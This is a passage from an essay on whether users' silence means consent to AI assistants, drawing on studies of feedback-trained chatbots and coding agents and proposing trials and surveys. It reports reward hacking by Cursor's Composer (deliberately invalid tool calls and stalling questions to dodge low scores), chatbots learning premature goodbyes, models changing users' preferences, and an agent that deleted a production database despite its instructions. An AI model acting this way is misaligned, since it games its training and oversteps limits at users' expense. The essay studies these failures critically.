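In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply from Meta's chatbot was to get a heart reaction from a real user. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers labelled every reply without a heart 0, so a reply that a user silently appreciated counted the same as one they hated. Amazon's rule for Alexa was based on the opposite assumption about silence.

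They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, but gave predicted hearts a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
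| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Both versions trained on hearts also scored lower on safety. They became more cheerful and asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" One answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

The goodbyes came from the training data. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading responses themselves, which they acknowledge doesn't scale. A company that looked only at hearts would have released the version with the lowest helpfulness score.

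When a model ends a conversation early, it also discourages the user from typing an objection. Han and colleagues did not report complaints, so their results don't show that the voice rate fell. But if Meta had rewarded the model for fewer complaints in the chat, the model could have earned that reward too by saying goodbye.

Han and colleagues call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", which goes further than their evidence. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave, so it predicts hearts very well. The link between hearts and anything else is weaker. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in the second week were about 8 percent higher, and returning is itself only a form of compliance.

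### Cursor's coding model

Cursor trains its Composer model with rewards based on how developers respond, so this case is closest to the danger described by *d* × *v*. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

Cursor's AI model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. This removed failures from the training data, and Composer's own behaviour determined which ones. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

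Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask some clarifying questions, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

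Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, who are less forgiving than a simulated test. They use each trick to find and fix a flaw in the training. This is a good reason to use real feedback, and Cursor did catch both problems. But Composer's tricks left visible traces in broken calls and missing edits. Developers who have given up on correcting the model leave no such trace and don't report the problem.

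The drop in dissatisfied messages that Cursor reported could come from a change in either *d* or *v*. Responses also became 10.3 percent faster in the same comparison, which may explain some of the drop. Telling *d* and *v* apart will matter more as agents work for hours without supervision. Cursor expects developers to give less frequent but clearer feedback on such tasks, because they will judge a finished result. Developers will also have more edits that they could miss.

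### When implicit feedback helps

Training on users' reactions can also improve a model. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had objected to, then tested whether training on the rewrites worked better when the stronger model took the objection into account. It did on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests.

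The benefit was apparently limited because a stronger model could write an answer about as good without the user's objection. A scoring model that was given the objection compared rewrites that used it with rewrites based on the original request alone, and rated the ones that used it higher only 48 percent of the time. Objections are also hard to find automatically. In conversations that people had labelled turn by turn, the best automatic method found only about 36 percent of the turns containing feedback.

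In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report clearer gains from the *WildFeedback* conversations. For each answer that had dissatisfied a user, the model they were training wrote a new one in light of the objection. They then trained the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, and repeated the process. Their smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and the larger one from 55.1 to as much as 58.4.

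On AlpacaEval2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. Adjusted for answer length, it rose only from 39.7 to 42.7 percent. Most of that smaller rise came from a preliminary round of training on 491 conversations in which a user became satisfied after a correction. The WildBench result is better evidence for DRIFT, since the preliminary round barely changed that score. But WildBench's requests and the training data both come from WildChat, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of requests.

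DRIFT uses complaints that people have already made about another chatbot, so the model can't affect the voice rate in its own training data. This makes it much safer than rewarding a live model for receiving fewer complaints. DRIFT doesn't treat silence as approval, but it also learns nothing from users who kept quiet. If a company repeated the process after every release, problems that people had stopped mentioning would gradually disappear from the training data.

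Some signals also predict satisfaction without requiring anyone to complain. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations that the participants had rated. They measured features such as how often the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal and how long each turn took. Using only these measurements, a program correctly picked the higher-rated of two conversations 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70 percent of the time, and combining the two methods raised accuracy to 80 percent.

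Gooding and Grefenstette propose this as a reward, but they tested only its predictions and did not train an assistant with it. A signal can become less accurate once a model is rewarded for changing it. For example, assistants that repeated themselves got lower ratings, so a model trained to avoid repetition might learn to reword the same useless apology each time.

### Highly rated conversations that can harm users

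*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real people's conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The paper calls a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. For instance, someone might ask Claude whether her partner is abusive and accept its verdict without thinking it through, or send a break-up message that Claude wrote.

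Automated classifiers searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that an AI could disempower users. The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types of risk.

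Among conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. Some people who had sent a message written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". This pattern makes sense if people penalise harm only when they notice it.

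The study doesn't show that disempowerment causes high ratings. People who discuss personal troubles may be more grateful in general, although the pattern was similar across subjects. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less disempowering answer. Some people may also want to hand over certain decisions, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as harmful in itself.

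If a company trained on these ratings, it could reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a related risk using one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. This is mildly reassuring, but training with such a model may not remove the problem.

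### Rewards that a system can change

Training an AI system on an exact measure of everyone's satisfaction, including people who never complain, could still go wrong because the system can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They represent a person's state of mind by θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let *R*(θ, *a*) be how highly she rates action *a* when she is in that state. A system that tries to satisfy her at every moment maximises

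*R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + …

The system's actions can change θ, so it can raise the total either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that looks at least three steps ahead therefore gets the highest total by converting him, even though he objected at the start.

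Resignation lowers the voice rate, *v*, whereas an adaptive preference lowers *d*, because the user no longer wants the old prompt. Encouraging her to speak up wouldn't reveal a problem, because she would have no complaint.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with some of this. A system that looks only one step ahead may show people clickbait because it gets a click now, even though it loses their trust later. A system that looks further ahead would take that loss into account. But it would also have a reason to convert Bob, since converting him increases its reward only over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues conclude that neither a short nor a long horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

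"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. A system that uses only her initial preferences can trap her in them and work against her if she later changes her mind for good reasons. A system that uses only her final preferences has an incentive to do whatever makes her approve in the end. Another rule allows only policies that every possible version of her would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, which is safe but often leaves inaction as the only option. Each of the eight rules either permits bad influence or is too cautious.

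These examples are invented, so they show that an incentive can exist, but not how often real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. A company could still start by checking whether users changed their minds after trying both versions of a product, or only after the company removed one.

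### Whether AI systems have made users helpless

These studies show how training could produce false success, flattery or a product that ignores objections, and users of such a product could eventually learn to give up. None of the studies shows that a deployed AI system has made its users helpless, and none followed users over time to see whether they stopped objecting and then stayed passive after objecting began to work.

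Sharma and colleagues come closest, because they found people who relied on Claude for almost everything. One asked, "should I shower or eat first". Their classifiers flagged moderate or severe dependence in 3,850 conversations, and about a quarter of these users seemed to have lost or rejected support from other people. But someone who keeps asking for instructions is not passive in the way the dogs were, and they may have been struggling long before they used Claude. Because the study looked at each conversation separately, it can't show whether using Claude made these users less able to act by themselves.

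Moderate or severe signs of disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

Resignation is a more likely result than helplessness, because it only requires people to notice when their corrections fail. It would distort training just as much.

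## How to find out whether quiet users agree

Satisfied and resigned users leave the same logs when they stay silent, so studying the silence more closely won't tell them apart. A company can change the situation so that the two groups have reason to behave differently, or ask users in a way that makes disagreeing easy. An assistant in the middle of a conversation has fewer options, but it can rely less on silence.

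### Giving half the users a refusal that works

The most direct test is a randomised trial. The company picks half its users at random, gives them a way to refuse that takes effect, and compares complaints from the two halves. It shouldn't let users choose whether to take part, since the volunteers would mostly be people who still think objecting is worthwhile.

Giving people a way to refuse may not be enough. The company should also show them that refusing works, because most of the helpless dogs in the 1968 experiment began to escape only after the experimenters had dragged them to safety many times. It could start small by having the assistant tell the office worker that it is about to rename a file, invite her to press No, and leave the name alone when she does. After a few rounds, she could get a button that permanently restores the old Accept prompt, starting with the next edit.

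Suppose the makers of products A and B each run this trial with 500 users in each half. In A, each half contains 75 dissatisfied users, and 60 percent of them complain, which gives 45 complaints. If the demonstration convinces 50 of the 125 resigned users that objecting works, and 60 percent of those 50 complain, that adds 30 complaints. B has no resigned users, so it gains no complaints this way.

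| Per 500 users | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 300 | 425 |
| Dissatisfied, not given up | 75 | 75 |
| Given up | 125 | 0 |
| Complaints without the new refusal | 45 | 45 |
| Complaints with the new refusal | 75 | 45 |

The trial revealed a difference between two products that had looked identical. If the new refusal made no difference, a gap as large as A's would occur by chance only three or four times in a thousand. A weaker demonstration would be much harder to interpret. If it convinced only 10 of the 125, complaints would rise by 6, and the company would need about 9,500 users in each half to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

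Users who work together should be in the same half of the trial. If the office worker gets her old prompt back and the man at the next desk doesn't, he may complain because she has something he lacks. Assigning whole offices at random avoids this, but the trial then needs more people because colleagues tend to behave alike.

### Interpreting the result

A rise in complaints shows the minimum amount of dissatisfaction that was missing from the old log. The 30 extra complaints in A come from a half in which 155 unhappy people had been silent: the 125 who had given up and the 30 dissatisfied users who didn't write in.

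But an easier channel can also attract trivial complaints. If 30 of B's 425 satisfied users asked for a darker background through it, B's complaints would also rise from 45 to 75. The company can have someone sort the complaints without knowing which half each came from. The company can also look at what people do after they refuse. Someone who restores the old prompt and still uses it a month later has put up with dozens of extra clicks a day to keep it, while someone who switches back the next morning was probably curious.

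Practising refusal might also make people think the company wants them to refuse. The company could check this by running the same practice before a change that nearly everyone likes. If refusals rise there too, the practice itself is causing some of them.

If complaints about A stay at 45, that doesn't prove that users consent. The number would also stay the same if the demonstration convinced nobody. Users won't complain if they are still afraid, haven't noticed the problem or closed the message about the button without reading it.

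Still, a flat result is some evidence, and its strength depends on how good the demonstration is. Suppose a company initially thinks its users are equally likely to resemble A or B. If the trial has a 70 percent chance of producing a clear rise when users resemble A, and no chance when they resemble B, a flat result lowers the probability of A from 50 percent to about 23 percent. If the 70 percent chance were 20 percent instead, the probability would fall only to about 44 percent.

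The company can estimate that chance by trying the demonstration on users it knows have given up, such as those who complained last year, got no reply, and told an interviewer they had stopped bothering. If they start objecting again, the absence of new objections from other users is stronger evidence that those users agree. If they stay silent, the company needs a better demonstration before it concludes anything about the rest.

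### Asking a random sample

The trial can show that some silent users are unhappy, but it doesn't explain why, and it misses people who have already left. To learn why and to hear from those who left, the company has to ask people directly, and it should choose them at random from everyone who used the product over the past year.

Leaving out former users can make a product look better as it gets worse. Suppose 600 of 1,000 current users are content, but only 50 of the 250 people who quit during the year were. A survey of current users would find 60 percent content, while the figure for everyone who used the product that year is 52 percent. If all the remaining unhappy users quit too, the survey figure would rise to 100 percent.

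People who have given up on complaining may also ignore a survey. If the company surveys 200 people and 120 reply, 78 of whom are content, the share of content people in the sample could be from 39 to 79 percent, depending on the 80 who didn't reply. That range is still much narrower than the 0 to 91 percent from A's complaint log. Phoning those 80 people would narrow it more than emailing the same questions to thousands of others, because a larger sample with the same share of missing replies leaves the range just as wide.

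The replies can also be biased, because some people say yes to almost any statement. Agreeing is polite and takes less thought than disagreeing. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. It means a questionnaire can have the same problem it was meant to solve, since people can go along with a question as easily as with an update.

One remedy is to ask two random halves of the sample opposite questions. The first half answers "Do you prefer automatic saving?" and the second answers "Do you prefer approving each change?" Let *a* be the share of people who say yes to anything and *p* the share of the others who prefer automatic saving. Then

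yes to the first question = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

yes to the second question = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

The two shares add up to 1 + *a*. If 68 percent say yes to the first question and 52 percent to the second, the total is 120 percent, so *a* is 20 percent. Putting that into the first line gives a *p* of 60 percent, whereas a company that had asked only the first question would have reported 68 percent.

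This assumes that everyone else has a preference and answers honestly. It wouldn't detect people who praise automatic saving under both wordings because they think the company built it and wants praise. Asking "Which would you use tomorrow if you could have either?" gives people nothing to say yes to, but they may still choose the answer they think the company wants. People who have adapted to the update may also sincerely choose it when comparing the versions from memory, so it is better to let them use each version for a week before asking.

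### Letting people disagree unseen

Someone who is afraid to object has little reason to trust a survey. Political scientists face this distrust when they ask people in authoritarian countries about the president. In the Levada Center's monthly polls in 2024, 85 to 87 percent of respondents in Russia said they generally approved of Vladimir Putin's activities (IStories, 2024), but some may have feared giving the wrong answer.

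A list experiment lets people disagree without anyone knowing that they have. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of politicians, and each person says how many of them she supports, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list with Putin added. Since the groups are otherwise alike,

share who support Putin = average count with Putin − average count without him

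If the averages are 2.0 and 1.2, about 80 percent support him. The researchers can't tell who the other 20 percent are, so those people run little risk by answering honestly.

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) used this method in early 2015 and estimated his support at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly, so most of the approval seemed sincere. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), by Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the new list estimates put his support 10 to 20 percentage points lower than opinion polls did.

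But they also ran placebo experiments, which used the same list format for questions where people should have little to hide. These suggested that the format produces estimates that are too low, perhaps because a longer list is harder to count carefully. The gap could therefore reflect fear, the method, or both. In a summary for PONARS Eurasia, the researchers wrote that Putin's true support was considerably more uncertain than it had seemed in 2015.

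A company could give one group of employees three harmless statements, such as "I have used the assistant on my phone", and ask each person how many are true of her. Another group would get the same three and a fourth, "I would go back to the old prompt if I could." If the averages were 1.3 and 1.7, about 40 percent would want the old prompt back. The company would need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who answers "four" reveals that she wants the old prompt back.

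The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and counts that typically vary by about one, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for asking all 1,000 directly. A company could use a list experiment to distinguish 40 percent of its users being unhappy from 15 percent, but not to reliably detect a difference of 5 points.

It also helps only with people who hide their views. The clerk who fears her manager and the team leader who praises the update in meetings might both answer a list honestly. It doesn't help with a resigned user, who would probably have told an interviewer the truth if she thought it worth replying, or with a user who hasn't noticed the missing clause and so has nothing to hide.

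### Counting duplicate reports

City governments have a similar problem. A neighbourhood that reports few fallen trees may have few of them, or its residents may rarely call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, distinguishes between these explanations without a separate count of fallen trees. It uses duplicate reports, which are further reports about an incident that someone has already reported.

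The first report depends on both things, since a tree has to fall and a resident has to call. After that, everyone knows that the tree is down, so the number of further calls depends only on how readily people report it. In the simplest version,

reporting rate = number of duplicates / total time the incidents stayed open after their first report

Suppose two offices each report ten faults in an assistant, and in each office those faults stay open for a total of 100 days after the first report. One office sends 50 duplicate reports and the other sends 5, so their rates are 0.5 and 0.05 reports per fault per day. If reports arrive at a steady rate, a new fault waits about 2 days for its first report in the first office and 20 days in the second. A fault that goes away by itself after 30 days would almost never go unreported in the first office, but would have about a 22 percent chance of going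 unreported in the second. The second office's ten reported faults therefore suggest that it had about thirteen.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied their method to New York and Chicago and found large differences in reporting between areas, which correlated with socioeconomic disparities. They think it could also work for software bugs, where reporting rates may depend on who is affected. The method requires a record of duplicate reports, so a software team that deletes duplicates to tidy its list loses the data it needs.

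The method doesn't work where nobody reports anything, because there are no duplicates to count. It can also give the wrong result if the first report affects whether other people report. A worker who sees that a colleague has already reported a fault may not report it again, which would make her office look more reluctant to report than it is.

Even when the method based on duplicates works, it counts faults rather than unhappy people. It could show the company that contracts are losing clauses more often than the log suggests. But everyone already knows that the update replaced the Accept prompt, and duplicates can't show how many silent users mind that change.

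### What an assistant should do in a conversation

An assistant can't randomise or survey the one person it is talking to, but it can create the conditions under which Simmons says silence expresses consent, and look for other evidence when those conditions don't hold.

The assistant should start by telling the user about any change she would want to know about, before making it if possible. If it removes a clause while tidying a contract, it should say what it removed and where to find the earlier draft, not just "I've tidied the contract." It shouldn't list every comma it moved, because she would stop reading before she reached the clause.

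Refusing should take a user no more effort than agreeing. If "yes" takes one click, "no" should too, and she shouldn't have to give a reason. She should also be able to refuse the whole practice, not just one instance. A user who undoes the same kind of edit three times probably wants the assistant to stop making it.

When a user objects, the assistant should act on the objection in a way she can see. Showing her a restored paragraph, for example, is better than promising to be more careful, because a promise can leave her unsure whether anything changed. If the assistant can't do what she asks, it should say so plainly, so that she can take the problem elsewhere instead of repeating a correction that will never work.

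The assistant should also notice when a user stops objecting before the problem is fixed. Suppose she corrects the assistant three times and then goes quiet. Her silence is probably a good sign if the third correction worked. Otherwise, she has more likely given up, and the assistant should return to the problem without waiting for a fourth correction.

Finally, the assistant should need an explicit yes before it does something with serious or permanent effects. A rough rule is to ask when

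*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that she would object if she understood the action, *L* is what she would lose if the assistant went ahead anyway, and *c* is what it costs her to answer. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that she dislikes a new order for her photos, and restoring the old one takes a minute. The expected loss is six seconds, so a ten-second question isn't worth asking. If there is only a one-in-fifty chance that she wants to keep some files, but losing them would cost her ten hours of work, the expected loss is 12 minutes and the assistant should ask.

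The assistant may be 98 percent sure in the second case and still be wrong to go ahead. An undo button reduces *L*, but only if she notices the problem while the button still works. Some losses, such as losing the only copy of a letter from a dead parent, can't be measured in minutes, and in those cases the assistant should ask first.

### A newsletter and a charity's records

A volunteer asks an assistant to tidy twelve articles for a club newsletter, one at a time. It turns the first into bullet points, and she writes, "Paragraphs, please." It apologises, but the second article comes back in bullets too. "Paragraphs!" she writes. The third has bullets again, and she only writes "next".

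At that point, the assistant should look back and see that she stopped objecting while the bullets continued, even though a count of objections would show an improvement. It might write, "You asked for paragraphs twice and I kept using bullets. I've changed all three articles back and will use paragraphs for the rest." It doesn't need her permission, because she has already said what she wants and can reverse the change in seconds. She may just write "next" again, but this time she is responding to a correction that worked.

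In the second conversation, the treasurer of a small charity asks an assistant to free up storage. The assistant proposes deleting 240 folders of old donation records. "The auditor might want some of those," he writes. It replies that all of them are more than six years old and proposes the deletion again. He writes, "Fine, do what you like."

His answer is an explicit yes, and most systems would record it as approval. But he gave it just after the assistant had dismissed his objection, and nobody can restore the folders once they are deleted. The assistant should address the objection first. It could write, "I didn't check your point about the auditor. Thirty-one of these folders are from years she has asked about, so I'll leave them alone. I can delete the other 209 permanently, or move them to the archive, where you can still get them back. I won't do either until you choose."

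He writes "archive", and the assistant moves them. If he had written "delete the 209", it should have deleted them without asking a third time, because he would have known what he was losing and had an easy alternative. If he had closed his laptop and gone home, all 240 folders would still have been there in the morning. In the newsletter case, the assistant could act on its best guess when the volunteer said little. Here a wrong guess would be permanent, so the assistant has to leave the folders alone until he answers.

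### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Among other things, Anthropic wants Claude to consider autonomy, including a user's right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it the user's way.

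Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also pay attention to the user's wellbeing. If a user says that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

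OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists five core values in the version of 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally, which requires a lot of guessing.

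It also limits how a model may use a guess about a user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The same principle would rule out recording the office worker's silence as approval, however likely it was that she approved.

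Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes how a model might help someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it. If she then says nothing, her silence is slightly better evidence that she agrees than if the model had used the priority without telling her.

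According to Infobae, OpenAI also judges how users like their answers by their comments and context. This is sensible for users who comment, but a user who has given up asking for shorter answers provides no new evidence. The model has to keep applying her earlier requests and not treat her silence as a change of mind.

Several of OpenAI's examples concern when to ask. In one, a user wants chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions her severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI counts both ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking as mistakes. In another example, from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if she confirms.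 If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask anything.

The rules are stricter when the model acts on someone's behalf. Clubic reports that before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose specific limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would be in the user's interest. If it can't honestly get a $150 airline fee waived, it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

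The new version also lowers the authority of the rule on controlling and communicating side effects. OpenAI used to place it at the highest level, and users can now override it. thezvi regrets this, but explains that users have to override principles at this level explicitly, whereas they can override weaker guidelines implicitly. If so, a user who says nothing about side effects hasn't waived the rule, which is how it should work.

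His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. I think this is fair for the pad thai example, where almost anyone would mention the allergy. The treasurer's "Fine, do what you like" is harder, because it is a clear instruction and the assistant has to notice what came just before it.

OpenAI said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its document, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. The documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, but the models can fall short, so users still need an undo button.

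### Too many questions

One objection to asking users is that constant questions make their consent less meaningful, as with the approval fatigue among Claude Code's users. An assistant that interrupts every few minutes is also unhelpful, even when nothing goes wrong, and Anthropic tells Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

The objection is right about frequent questions, but it is a reason to ask fewer and better ones. The permission tool that Li and colleagues built turns each answer into a reusable rule, so it interrupts the user only when the agent goes beyond what she has already allowed. She can also set a firm limit in advance, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers, and the tool blocks any attempt without asking her.

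On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, the tool let 98.3 percent of harmless actions through without asking and caught 99.4 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Li and colleagues assembled those sequences themselves, so the results may overstate the tool's accuracy. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 unauthorized actions. That is a good result for a tool that rarely interrupts, but even one missed action could do serious harm, such as deleting a database.

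For permanent actions, the system should therefore require explicit approval that the model can't bypass. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single step. Its instructions prohibited destructive operations, but the system didn't ask anyone to approve the deletion. Asking once at that point would have added almost nothing to the fatigue users feel from approval requests.

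A company can also decide which questions to keep asking by tracking how often users refuse each kind of request. If they refuse one kind about as often as they misclick, they are probably learning to click without looking, and the company should replace the prompt with an undo button or a standing permission. It should keep such a prompt only when a rare mistake would be very serious, and should occasionally use a swapped prompt like Anthropic's to test whether users still read it.

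### Taking people at their word

The second objection is that doubting every yes is disrespectful. A competent adult who says she is happy with an update doesn't want her software to ask whether she has merely lost hope. Khader's warning about adaptive preferences applies here too. Repeating a question also pressures people, because it suggests that their first answer was wrong.

I agree that an assistant should normally accept a clear yes from someone who could easily have said no. It should ask again only when something specific has gone wrong, as it had with the treasurer, whose objection the assistant had ignored one message earlier. Even then, it should ask about the folders rather than his state of mind. The assistant treats him as the person who decides when it asks "Do you want me to delete these or archive them?", but not when it asks "Are you sure you aren't just giving in?"

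This objection applies even less to the tests for companies, because they examine the company's complaint channel, not anyone's sincerity. A user who likes the update can ignore the new button without being asked to justify it. Inferring her agreement from a log without ever giving her a chance to refuse would be more disrespectful.

Some disrespect may be unavoidable. An assistant that takes people at their word will sometimes act on a resigned yes without being able to tell, and one that checks more often will annoy people who meant what they said. I would rather it take people at their word when the action is easy to reverse, but ask before destroying something, because an unnecessary question is a small insult compared with the loss it might prevent.
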